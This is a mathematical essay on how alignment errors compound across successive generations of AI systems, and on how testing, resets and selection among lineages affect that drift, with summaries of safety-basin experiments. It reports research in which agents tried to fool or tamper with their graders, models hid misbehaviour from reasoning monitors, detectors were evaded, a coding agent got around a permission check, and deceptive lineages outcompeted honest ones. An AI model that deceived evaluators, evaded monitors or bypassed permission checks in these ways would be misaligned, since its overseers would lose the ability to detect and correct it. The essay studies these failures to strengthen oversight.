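### Errors that last several generations

A flaw may also persist for a few generations and then disappear, as when successive systems learn from the same contaminated dataset until someone replaces it. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors that successive generations add, and let the typical size of each error remain σ = 0.1.

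When errors are independent, each generation adds σ² = 0.01 to the variance. With ρ = 0.5, the new error tends to have the same sign as the inherited one, because the inherited error includes the previous generation's contribution. The two reinforce each other, and each generation adds 0.0233 to the variance. The stationary variance grows by the same factor:

(1 + aρ)/(1 − aρ) = 1.4/0.6 = 2.33.

Dividing 18 by 2.33 gives an exponent of 7.7. Jung's theorem covers this case because persistent noise makes x depend on the previous two generations instead of one.

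Persistence also makes an escape harder to notice. On the most likely escape route, the part of each error that the previous one doesn't predict is at most 1.7 times its usual size. If errors are independent, the last error on the most likely route is 3.6 times the noise scale.

With ρ = 0.9, the exponent is only 2.9. As ρ approaches 1, the exponent falls to 2 and the error becomes a permanent bias, drawn once at the start of the lineage. About 4.6% of lineages would have a bias larger than 0.2 in either direction, which would leave them with no resting point inside the basin. Negative correlation raises the exponent, to 42 at ρ = −0.5. Such a correlation could arise if auditors concentrated on whatever went wrong last time and slightly overcompensated.

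AI systems that check other AI systems are a likely source of persistent error. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that a checker with the same architecture as the system it checks will have the same blind spots. If the system produces a plausible falsehood, a checker with similar training is likely to accept it. The paper's model includes a "correlation penalty", a number that multiplies the tendency to drift when AI does the checking. The paper assumes that this number is much larger than 1 and does not estimate it. The problem could be worse in a lineage, where the checker may descend from the system that introduced the flaw.

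The exponent developers calculate depends on how they estimate the stationary spread. Suppose they know that correction leaves 80% of an inherited error and that a generation typically adds an error of 0.1. If they assume that successive errors are independent, they will calculate an exponent of 18. If they instead record the errors of a long lineage, they will observe a spread of 0.25 and calculate the correct exponent of 7.7, even if they don't know that the errors are correlated.

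### The weakest direction

Correction may work much better on some components of alignment error than on others. For example, suppose a basin's edge is at 1 and σ = 0.1 in every direction, and a is 0.8 in every direction except one, where it is 0.95. Correction in that direction removes only a twentieth of the error in each generation, so the spread is 0.32, the edge is 3.1 spreads away, and the exponent is 4.9.

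Nearly all escapes go through the weak direction. About 280,000 independent directions with a = 0.8 would together produce the same hazard. Averaging the contraction factors hides this danger. If one of 20 directions is weak, the average is 0.81, and the exponent calculated from that average is about 17.

When correction is weak, a smaller bias is also enough to move the resting point to the edge of the basin. A bias of 0.05 moves it to 0.25 in a well-corrected direction, but all the way to the edge when a = 0.95. If one direction receives no correction, errors in it accumulate as a random walk, and the lineage lasts only a little over 100 generations however well developers correct the others.

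The hazards of independent directions add, so k equally weak directions have k times the hazard of one. Ten directions with a = 0.95 therefore reduce the expected lifetime from 1,900 generations to about 190. The exponent remains 4.9, since multiplying the hazard by k only subtracts ln k from ln T.

This rule assumes that each direction has its own edge, but a system might instead fail because of moderate errors in many directions at once. Suppose there are ten directions with a = 0.8, and a lineage fails when its total distance from the centre, the square root of the sum of the squared errors, exceeds 1. The typical distance is then 0.53. In any one generation after the settling period, an unchecked lineage would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being beyond that limit, compared with 1 in 51 million if each direction had its own edge. The exponent is 18 in both cases, so almost all of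 this difference comes from the prefactor.

### Directions that feed each other

An error of one kind may also cause errors of another kind. A system that judges poorly, for example, may train successors that behave badly. Jung's simulated process, which has two components, has this structure:

next x₁ = 0.8x₁ + x₂ + σz₁

next x₂ = 0.5x₂ + σz₂

Each component shrinks if the other is zero. But suppose a lineage has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.8. Without noise, the next generation has x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4, and the one after that has x₁ = 1.04, which is past an edge at 1. The lineage has then failed, even though both errors would eventually shrink to zero if the pull continued beyond the edge.

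Mathematicians call such a system non-normal (a term unrelated to the normal distribution). Its eigenvectors, the directions along which an error shrinks without turning, are not at right angles, which lets some errors grow before they decay. In Jung's example, the coupling raises the stationary variance of x₁ from 2.78σ² to 11.4σ². With σ = 0.1 and an edge at x₁ = 1, the exponent falls from 18 to 4.4. Persistent noise works the same way, because the lingering flaw acts as a hidden x₂ that keeps pushing x₁.

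Troude and Sornette (2025), in *Phase Transitions Without Instability*, extend Kramers' law to systems of this kind in continuous time. They consider two variables, one of which drives the other, and use κ for the imbalance between the two directions of influence. A threshold, κ_c, compares how quickly the driving variable returns to rest with how strongly it affects the other. When the driving variable returns quickly, the other behaves as if the variance of its noise were larger by a factor of

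1 + (κ/κ_c)².

The resting points remain stable throughout. In their numerical example, raising κ/κ_c from 0.1 to 5 multiplies the noise variance by about 26, and the predicted escape rate rises from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 per unit of time. They report excellent agreement with simulations, but each simulation ran for only 100,000 units of time. That is too short to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁷, so the lowest figure depends on the formula.

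Testing each direction separately would not reveal this amplification, because each direction passes its own test. To detect it, developers would have to deliberately introduce one kind of error into a system and look for other kinds in its successors over at least two or three generations.

### Two models of average drift

Two papers from 2026 contain equations for how alignment changes as AI systems improve. Both resemble the biased map with the noise left out.

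Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a method for monitoring a model that repeatedly improves its own work. For the average drift they use the recurrence

next average drift = L × (current average drift + μ),

where μ is the average gain in quality per cycle and L is a constant that relates changes in quality to drift. If L is below 1, the drift approaches Lμ/(1 − L). Setting L = 0.8 and μ = 0.0625 gives a bias of 0.05 and a resting point of 0.25, as in the example above.

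Sahoo and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 189 tasks, 63 each in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. Each task ran for up to 20 cycles. In each cycle they prompted the model to revise its answer, but they did not train a new model. A drift index measured how much each answer differed from the original in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution. They calibrated the thresholds on 18 tasks over 3 cycles, though elsewhere the paper gives the number of tasks as six. The quality score rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The drift index averaged 0.335, below the threshold of 0.44.

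This average is a poor guide to how often a task crosses the threshold. The index had a standard deviation of 0.12, so a value one standard deviation above the average is 0.455, which exceeds the threshold. The paper also reports in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did, so it is hard to tell how often the process settled. The tests do not estimate L, so they don't show whether the recurrence describes the drift.

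Another bound in the paper, on drift when changes in quality average zero, is too optimistic. It adds up the absolute sizes of these changes, which can't cancel, so it should grow in proportion to the number of cycles rather than with the square root of that number, as the paper claims.

Catalini and colleagues model alignment as something that people have to maintain. Let τ be the degree of alignment, from 0 to 1. In simplified notation, their equation is

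rate of change of τ = M(1 − τ) − Dτ.

Here M is the human time spent on steering and checking AI. The drift pressure, D, grows with the gap between the tasks that AI can do cheaply and those that people can afford to check. Alignment settles at M/(M + D), so if M is three times D, it settles at 0.75, which is 0.25 short of full alignment. If people stop checking while the gap remains, alignment decays exponentially towards zero. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen as computing power grows, which would raise D and lower the level at which alignment settles unless oversight grew too. In a lineage, this would be a bias that increases over the generations.

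These equations describe averages without random errors, so neither gives an expected lifetime. If the edge of the basin lies beyond the resting point, the average never reaches it and the lineage appears to last forever. If the edge comes before the resting point, the lineage crosses it after a fixed number of generations. For the biased map with a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, the average path is the same at every noise level, but the expected lifetime is about 10¹⁹ generations at σ = 0.05, 340,000 at σ = 0.1 and roughly 150 at σ = 0.2.

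### How much of a model's error is random

Estimating a lifetime therefore requires separating systematic from random error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, attempted this for individual models. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The study calls the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For a single pass-or-fail test of a program, this share equals the pass rate. If the model passes 90% of the time, the total error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance. A test that the model always fails contributes only bias.

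The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were frontier reasoning models in summer 2025 but are now several releases old. The models answered each question on science, general knowledge and safety at least 30 times, and attempted each of 500 programming tasks 30 times. On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, but this example was chosen because its variance was among the highest.

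The share of error due to variance differed across models and tasks. The most consistent finding was that variance made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning, but even on the same question, variance made up more of the error in the longer half of a model's attempts, though accuracy was similar. Model size had a less consistent effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of variance tended to rise with size, although the trend was noisy. Building a successor is a very long task, so these results suggest that random error could contribute substantially to σ.

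Hägele and colleagues don't measure σ, however. They measured how much a fixed model's answers vary, whereas σ describes how much successors differ when developers repeat the training. The two are related if AI systems do the development work, because random error in one generation can then become systematic error in the next. For example, a model might choose a good reward function in nine attempts out of ten, which would appear as variance in the study, but if a successor is trained with the tenth choice, that choice affects all its behavior.

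Averaging several attempts can reduce the random part of the error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If independent grading errors caused all the noise in a lineage, averaging four graders would halve σ and raise the exponent from 18 to 72. But if the errors of any two graders had a correlation of 0.5, adding graders could not reduce the variance by more than half, so the exponent could not exceed 36.

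Bias may matter more as systems improve. Hägele and colleagues distinguish a model's failure to follow its training objective from a flaw in the objective itself. They believe their tasks had no significant flaws in the objective, because the correct answers were clear. They worry that where an objective is poorly specified, its flaws would become the main source of error, because more capable models would follow it more accurately and consistently. For a lineage, that would mean a smaller σ around a resting point that stays displaced.

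To measure b and σ directly, developers would have to train many successors from the same predecessor and compare their alignment errors. The average would show the combined effect of correction and bias, and the scatter would show σ. Developers would also need to vary the data and the graders between runs, since a flaw shared by all runs would look like bias even if it lasted only one generation.

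## Testing, rejecting and resetting successors

In the calculations so far, every successor replaces its predecessor, however badly its training went. Developers could instead test each successor and discard those that fail, or occasionally return to an older system they trust. How much either measure lengthens the lineage's lifetime depends on how the lineage would otherwise escape the basin.

### A test that misses one bad successor in ten

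Let m be the probability that a test passes a successor outside the basin. If accidents happen with probability p per generation and the test misses each one independently, the accident hazard falls from p to pm. At σ = 0.1, where accidents cause nearly all failures, the ceiling on T rises from 1/p to 1/(pm). With p = 0.001 and m = 0.1, the expected lifetime rises from 1,000 generations to 10,000.

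Gradual escapes need a different test. A lineage that drifts out of the linear basin at σ = 0.1 typically lands only about 0.03 past the edge, and no realistic test could distinguish an error of 1.03 from one of 0.97. But developers can set the rejection threshold well inside the basin. Suppose the test rejects successors with errors above 0.5, again missing one in ten. A gradual escape usually includes at least three such errors, counting the exit itself, so developers get several chances to stop it. Even if they rebuild from the same predecessor after each rejection, the expected time to a gradual escape rises roughly a hundredfold. False alarms are rare, since only 0.27% of ordinary generations have errors that large.

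If a successor fails the test and its predecessor is itself near the edge, developers would do better to go back a few generations than to rebuild from that predecessor. If the predecessor's error is 0.8, about 92% of its successors will have errors above the bar. Developers who keep trying until one passes will accept a bad one more than half the time, because each attempt is another chance for the test to miss a bad successor.

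Retries can also cancel the benefit of testing against accidents. If the accident came from a contaminated dataset that nobody has found, each rebuilt successor is also bad, and about one in ten passes the test. Three attempts give a 27% chance that a bad successor passes, so T is about 3,700 generations instead of 10,000. With unlimited attempts, one always passes eventually, and T returns to 1,000. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the learning schedule rarely prevented emergent misalignment, which suggests that this worry is realistic. A rejection is useful mainly if developers look for its cause.

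### Misses that go together

Two tests that each miss 10% of bad successors will together miss 1%, provided that their misses are independent. If the misses have correlation r, the chance that both tests miss is m² + r·m(1 − m). With p = 0.001, the results are:

| Tests | Chance that all miss | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Two, independent | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 0.055 | 18,000 |
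| Any number, if 5% of bad successors are invisible to all | At least 0.05 | At most 20,000 |

The last row matters most for AI systems that check each other, because adding checkers of the same kind reduces only the misses they don't share.

Measuring m is difficult because developers need bad successors to test on and have to make them artificially. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates lie detectors, which try to tell whether a model believes what it is saying. To make models that lie without being told to, the researchers prompted a model to lie, then fine-tuned it on the transcripts with the prompt removed. Detectors could do substantially worse on these trained liars than on models of similar size that were prompted to lie. A value of m estimated from prompted lying could therefore be much too low. Even the trained liars may be unrepresentative, since lying in a deployed model could arise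 at any stage of training and look different inside the model. The researchers also did not train any model to evade the detectors, and they suggest that stronger claims of reliability may require contests between teams that include such training.

### Picking the best scorer

Developers may train many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose they train 100, each with a 0.001 chance of being bad, and their test misses a tenth of the bad ones. If a bad candidate that passes the test scores no higher than an honest one, the hazard is about 0.0001 and T is 10,000. But if it outscores every honest candidate, developers will choose a bad candidate whenever one passes, which happens in about 1% of generations, so T falls to 100. If they had trained only one candidate and not tested it, T would be 1,000, ten times as long.

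Real candidates probably fall between these cases. There is some evidence that AI systems put effort into the score itself. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their activity trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. It also cites an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

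### Training against the detector

Using a test only to reject successors puts some selection pressure on the lineage, but much less than using its verdicts as a training signal. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) studied the use of verdicts in training on human-style preferences between answers, and found that it could lead to either honesty or evasion of the detector. When the researchers examined their detector by hand on one example, its verdict depended heavily on whether the answer was true, but also partly on irrelevant features, and they could write a sensible answer that exploited this weakness. If a person can find such an answer by hand, training may find one too.

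Suppose that a test catches 90% of accidents at first, but each generation of training against it reduces the catch rate by a tenth of its current value. After ten generations it catches 31%, and after twenty 11%. The catch rates over all generations sum to 9, so the test prevents only as many accidents as would normally occur in nine generations. This raises T from 1,000 to about 1,009. A test that kept its original catch rate would raise T to 10,000, which is a strong reason to keep at least one test out of the training process.

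Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal built two toy models for their Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which is about the loss of alignment over many steps. In one model, training against a detector degrades the detector, as in the calculation above. In the other, the loss of alignment slows, eventually growing roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

A separate illustration shows how selection can produce a logarithm. Suppose developers try one change after another and keep a change only if it scores higher than every earlier candidate. If the scores are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the nth candidate has a 1/n chance of setting a record. The expected number of changes kept is

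1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58,

which is 7.5 after a thousand tries and 14.4 after a million. If each change kept adds 0.05 to the alignment error and nothing corrects it, the average error reaches 0.37 after a thousand tries and 0.72 after a million. It takes about 270 million tries to reach the edge at 1. If every try added 0.05, twenty would be enough.

Such a slowdown would make a lineage last much longer, even without any pull toward the centre. However, it depends on the candidates coming from a fixed distribution. More capable systems may propose better changes, so that records keep arriving at a steady rate and the loss of alignment does not slow.

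### Returning to a trusted reference

Resetting means that every k generations, developers build the next system from a trusted reference instead of from the latest system in the lineage. Suppose the reference has an alignment error of zero. Errors from before the reset no longer matter, so ordinary noise has only k generations in which to carry the lineage to the edge. The path-cost formula for the linear basin then gives an exponent of

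18/(1 − a^(2k)) at σ = 0.1.

The effect on the running example is large for frequent resets and small for rare ones:

| Reset every | Exponent | T without accidents | T with p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 50 | 7 × 10²² | 1,000 |
| 3 generations | 24.4 | 1 trillion | 1,000 |
| 5 generations | 20.2 | 19 billion | 1,000 |
| 10 generations | 18.2 | 1.8 billion | 1,000 |
| Never | 18 | 530 million | 1,000 |

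The last column never changes because an accident can happen in a single generation. Resetting also helps little against heavy-tailed noise, because even resetting in every generation does no more than perfect correction, which barely lengthened T under Student-t noise. A reset might still bring back a lineage that had already left the basin, limiting the failure to k generations, but only if people could still carry it out.

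Resets help most where correction is weak. In a direction with no correction, a reset every three generations caps the variance at 3σ², which raises the expected lifetime from a little over 100 generations to about 390 million. Resets also limit the error that builds up from a constant bias. With a bias of 0.05 per generation and a reset every three generations, the average error never exceeds 0.122, and the exponent rises from 10.1 to 18.8.

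Resetting has drawbacks. If developers reset every generation, the trusted reference builds every new system and there is no longer a lineage. If they reset less often, they lose any improvements they can't transfer safely. They also need a trustworthy reference. Suppose its true error is 0.3, which is under two stationary spreads and could easily go unnoticed. Resetting to it every three generations gives an exponent of 17.5, slightly worse than never resetting, because each reset restores an error that correction had been removing.

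Restoring a model's old weights may not undo a safety failure. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how safety failures persist across updates, gives the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check. If the agent saves the trick as a reusable skill, later agents can use it, and a model trained on their work may learn it too. Removing the original source then leaves these effects in place. A complete reset of a lineage would have to cover the stored skills, memories, generated data and graders as well as the model.

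### Selection among many lineages

If several lineages run in parallel, people or markets decide which of them receive more computing power and produce more successors. This adds selection to inheritance and random error. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In this equation, selection changes the average of any trait by the covariance between that trait and relative reproductive success, and any change in transmission is added to that.

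In the running example, selection that rewards misalignment acts like the constant push from a biased grader. If a system's share of resources grows as e^x, where x is its error, a system at the edge of the basin receives 2.7 times as much as one at the centre. With a spread of 0.167, selection adds 0.028 to the average error in each generation before correction. This moves the population's resting point to 0.11 and lowers the exponent from 18 to 14.2. If selection favoured systems with small errors instead, it would strengthen the pull toward the centre.

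Harris models AI systems that design their descendants. Biological mutations are mostly small and random, but an AI may design a successor that has little in common with it. He therefore arranges all possible programs in a branching tree where a lineage can't return to an earlier program. Each program determines how likely it is to design each possible successor, while people control its fitness, meaning the computing resources they give its descendants.

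Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because a program can have worse and worse descendants. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. Locking resembles keeping a trusted reference, except that it preserves whatever earned the original its resources, whether or not that was alignment.

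He then divides fitness into a part from genuine capability and a part from deceiving human evaluators. Under the same conditions, selection drives both to their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 2, an honest system with 10 eventually loses its share of the population to deceptive systems with 12. How long this takes depends on how much faster the deceptive lineages grow. If they grow 5% faster per generation and start as one in a thousand, they make up half the population after about 142 generations.

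The proof assumes that AI systems inherit capability and deception independently. If deception made a system worse at designing capable successors, selection might reach a different balance. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems and any adjustment of their designs in response to what people do. He suggests allocating resources by objective performance on a well-defined task, which would remove the specific reward for deceiving people but could still reward systems for exploiting flaws in the task. He also points out that if one bad program can cause a catastrophe, good average behaviour in the population gives little protection. This is a serious limitation when estimating an expected lifetime, which ends at the first escape.

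Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated selection by an imperfect test. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value to the world and a signal that the test measures. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive but its value is negative. Models with better test scores leave more copies. When signal and value were uncorrelated, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from 25% to about 35%, because it favoured beliefs with a good signal and half of those were harmful. When signal and value were perfectly correlated, no deceptive beliefs remained.

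In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of beliefs, 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. The neutral group also included some beliefs that met the definition of deceptive, so the actual increase was probably less than 22 percentage points.

Eicher also compared ways of improving the test. An evaluator that became better at recognising value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average true value when used alone. Combining both with random changes in inherited beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points, raised true value and left test scores about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear which of them are necessary for this result. The simulated beliefs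 are abstract numbers, so the simulation can't be used to estimate a realistic m. It does suggest that a test has to keep improving when the population changes in response to it.

### Penalties that are too strong

False alarms looked nearly harmless in a single lineage, where they only require another training run, but they matter more when lineages compete. Lo and Zhao consider four types of AI: self-directed systems that spend all their resources on their own growth, compliant ones that spend some on helping people, ones that only display compliance, and ones that escape human control. People reduce the growth of any system they judge to be self-directed.

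In their example, compliance costs 10% of growth, display 15% and escape 20%, and people misjudge one system in ten. For a penalty π between 0 and 1, the growth factors relative to an unpenalised self-directed system are:

- self-directed: 1 − 0.9π
- compliant: 0.9 × (1 − 0.1π)
- display: 0.85
- escape: 0.8

Self-directed systems grow fastest if π is below 0.123, and compliant systems grow fastest if it is between 0.123 and 0.556. Above 0.556, systems that only display alignment grow fastest, because they are never penalised, while compliant systems are sometimes penalised by mistake. Lo and Zhao conclude that a harsher penalty can favour apparent alignment over real alignment.

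In this example, halving the errors is safer than doubling the penalty. If people misjudged one system in twenty instead of one in ten, the formula for the upper limit would give 1.11, which is more than the largest possible penalty, so compliance would win even with the penalty at full strength.

Lo and Zhao also ask what happens when control ends. Suppose alignment still reduces growth by 5% in each generation but no longer brings any reward. Over 50 generations, the ratio of fully aligned systems to self-directed ones falls to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, of its starting value. The population can change in this way without any individual lineage becoming less aligned.

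The decline may stop partway if some reward for alignment remains. In Lo and Zhao's model, a failure can strike all the systems in a lineage at once, and people may prefer to restore those that have helped them. Selection settles on systems that behave in an aligned way half the time if each generation has a 5% chance of such a failure, alignment carries a 10% penalty, restoration is perfectly accurate and the lineage cannot restore itself. That share is lower if restoration is less accurate or systems can repair themselves.

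The decline can take a long time to appear. In simulations of three cases with some remaining reward, the average share of aligned behaviour stayed at or above 87% for the first 50 generations after control ended. The long-run shares under selection were 48%, 38% and 20%, and the median time to come close to them was between 600 and 2,200 generations. Developers who relaxed their control and watched for 50 generations could easily conclude that alignment was stable. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions because the quantities behind them are hard to estimate.

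### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971, Manfred Eigen derived a limit on how much information a population of self-replicating molecules can preserve through imperfect copying. *Quasispecies Made Simple* describes his model, in which one sequence, the master sequence, reproduces fastest and all others are equally fit. If copying errors are frequent enough, the master disappears or survives only because other sequences occasionally mutate back into it. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* reports that in a finite population, the survivors then drift among possible sequences.

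Let q be the chance of copying one symbol correctly, L the length of the sequence and A the master's advantage in reproduction. A complete copy is correct with probability q^L. The master keeps up with its competitors only if A × q^L is above 1, so the longest sequence that selection can preserve is about

L = ln A/(1 − q).

*Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox* notes that this limit is easy to derive if one neglects mutations back to the master. With a tenfold advantage and 99% accuracy per symbol, the limit is 229 symbols. Harmless errors raise the limit. If half of all errors are neutral, it rises to 459 symbols by the formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*.

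Clark's compounding argument looks rather different in this model, because selection can replace the lineages that fail. If his 99.9% technique is in use and aligned lineages produce A times as many successors as misaligned ones, their share of the population settles at

(0.999A − 1)/(A − 1).

If aligned systems have a 1% advantage, about 90% of the population stays aligned indefinitely. With a 0.2% advantage, 50% does, and below about 0.1% the aligned lineages die out. A fairly small but reliable preference for aligned systems can therefore offset a failure rate that would otherwise eliminate them in the long run.

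This works only if people can recognise aligned lineages well enough to favour them. If deceptive lineages attract more resources, A is below 1 and no copying accuracy short of perfection will save the aligned ones. The argument also holds only if failures stay contained. With 100 lineages, each with a 0.001 chance of failure per generation, the first failure comes after about ten generations on average. For molecules, one failure doesn't matter because the rest of the population carries on. But if one escaped AI lineage could take control of the others or do irreversible damage, running more lineages would shorten the time to disaster.

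Eigen's model has no close counterpart to the basin, because it largely ignores mutation back to the master sequence. Correction in a basin moves almost every lineage back toward the centre, even if there is only one lineage and no selection. *Quasispecies Made Simple* compares models with and without back mutation and finds that whether a threshold appears depends on such assumptions. A sharp limit from molecular biology may therefore not apply to AI systems.

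Length corresponds roughly to the number of independent components of alignment that a lineage must preserve, and the basin takes the place of accurate copying. If aligned lineages have a 1% advantage and each component has the hazard of the linear basin, selection could preserve about 190 components at σ = 0.15 and about 5 million at σ = 0.1.

Selection may also favour robust systems over fitter ones, an effect biologists call survival of the flattest. In a two-dimensional version of the model that Harris reviews, a narrow peak of fitness 10 supports long-run growth of only 3.8 per generation if its width equals the typical size of a mutation, because most offspring land outside it. A peak of fitness 5 that is ten times as wide supports growth of 4.5, so its population eventually dominates. By analogy, selection among AI lineages might leave mostly systems whose behaviour is hard to change,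 which would be good if that behaviour was aligned but bad if it resisted correction. Harris warns that the calculation assumes random, symmetric mutations, which poorly describes AI systems that design their successors.

Eigen's limit also leads to a paradox. *Hypercycle* explains that early molecules would have needed help from proteins to copy themselves more accurately, but encoding a protein takes a longer sequence, which is harder to copy without that help. An AI lineage faces a similar circle if each generation rebuilds the system that checks it. More capable successors need a better checker, but a better checker is more complicated and so harder for the lineage to build correctly. Developers can break the circle by keeping the checker outside the lineage, with its own data and training, if they can keep it good enough to judge systems that may be more capable than it is.

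## What experiments show about the shape of real basins and the noise

Estimating a lineage's lifetime requires knowing the basin's width, the strength of the pull, and the size and shape of the noise. Researchers have measured something close to the width in language models with public weights, mostly by changing the weights and testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests. They have learned much less about the pull and the noise.

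### Random changes to the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved the weights of four chat models (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion weights) in a random direction. They scaled the direction to each layer, so that a move of 0.25 adds random numbers with a quarter of the overall size of the layer's weights. At points along the way, they gave each model 80 harmful requests and recorded the attack success rate, the share of requests it failed to refuse.

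Near the original weights, the attack success rate hardly changed. Further out it rose almost in a single step, and by a distance of 0.5 the models were completely broken. The same pattern appeared with a second set of harmful requests, and when an AI classifier, rather than a search for refusal phrases, judged the answers.

A model can become unsafe while it still works. At 0.25 in one direction, Llama 2 solved a simple sum correctly and also wrote a guide to spreading computer viruses. At 0.25 in the opposite direction it still refused, and at 0.5 in either direction it produced gibberish. A system that has just left the basin may therefore be competent enough to build a successor.

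Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, for mathematics, coding and general knowledge as well as safety. The safety basin was about as wide as the basin for basic abilities in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral. For Qwen2.5-7B they tested enough random directions to conclude, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of all directions leave the safety score intact at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. (That figure describes single weights and is not comparable with a lineage's σ.)

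Both studies suggest that basins grow with model size. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. Chen and colleagues report that a Qwen model with half a billion weights has a smooth landscape without a clear basin, and that basins appear and widen in larger models. The trend is encouraging, but these models are small by 2026 standards, and neither result shows whether it continues in much larger ones.

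The width of the basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Peng and colleagues define a score, VISAGE, that averages how far the attack success rate stays below 100% across randomly altered copies of a model. Removing the default system prompt cut this score from 74 to 21 for one version of Mistral. Developers could therefore bring the edge of the basin closer by changing only the system prompt.

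### Wide in most directions, narrow in a few

Training doesn't move a model in a random direction. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ten harmful examples, its attack success rate on 520 requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. With 100 harmful examples, the rate reached 95.4%, and the model moved further from its starting point with each pass through the data until it left the basin. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones kept the rate close to its original level.

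Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction and found that all of a model's abilities collapsed at the smallest distance they tested. Fine-tuning directions fell between this extreme and a random direction. Along the line between Qwen2.5-7B and an official later version of the same model, the safe region was broad, much like in a random direction. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions unlike the model's earlier training data, moved the model in a direction where the basin was narrower and its sides steeper. Ten steps of training on harmful data moved it in a direction where safety collapsed quickly but mathematics, coding and general knowledge survived.

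These results are compatible because a random change spreads over billions of dimensions. In a model with 7 billion weights, the component of a random move along any one chosen direction is typically about 1/84,000 of the move's length. A random move of 0.25 therefore shifts the model only about 0.000003 along a particular harmful direction. The basin could be extremely narrow in that direction, and the random test would almost never detect it. We therefore can't infer that 90% of training runs are safe from the finding that 90% of random directions are safe.

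*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a basin of this kind in Llama-2-7B, thick in one direction and thin in another. The paper defines an alignment direction as the difference between the weights of the aligned chat model and those of the unaligned base model. The model stays safe over a long distance along this direction but only a short distance along the direction produced by harmful fine-tuning.

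Their explanation is less convincing, because being at right angles to the alignment direction can't be enough to make a direction harmful. They argue that harmful training is dangerous because it moves the model at right angles to the alignment direction, and they report a cosine similarity of 0.0006 between the two directions (zero means a right angle). But random directions are also nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.0085, and Peng and colleagues found that random moves are safe over a considerable distance.

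Yang and colleagues nevertheless turned the idea into a useful training method, AsFT, which penalises movement away from the alignment direction. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, made some of them harmful, and measured the percentage of unsafe answers:

| Harmful share of training data | Unsafe answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe answers, AsFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 16.4% | 2.0% |
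| 10% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 24.4% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 6.0% |

Average accuracy on the intended task was slightly higher with the penalty than without it. If a similar method worked across generations, it would reduce the error that each generation adds in the harmful directions. Like resetting, the method depends on a trustworthy aligned model, which it uses to calculate the alignment direction.

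The intermediate scores in the table also suggest that safety does not always drop in a single step. A model that gives unsafe answers to 17.6% of requests has lost its safeguards for some kinds of request and kept them for others. The basin's edge may therefore be more gradual in the directions that training takes than in random ones.

### Several updates in a row

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a lineage by fine-tuning each of three models on four harmless tasks in succession: following instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, attack success rates after ordinary training were 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B (2.1% before this training), 44.2% for Llama-3.1-8B (3.2% before) and 16.6% for Qwen3-4B.

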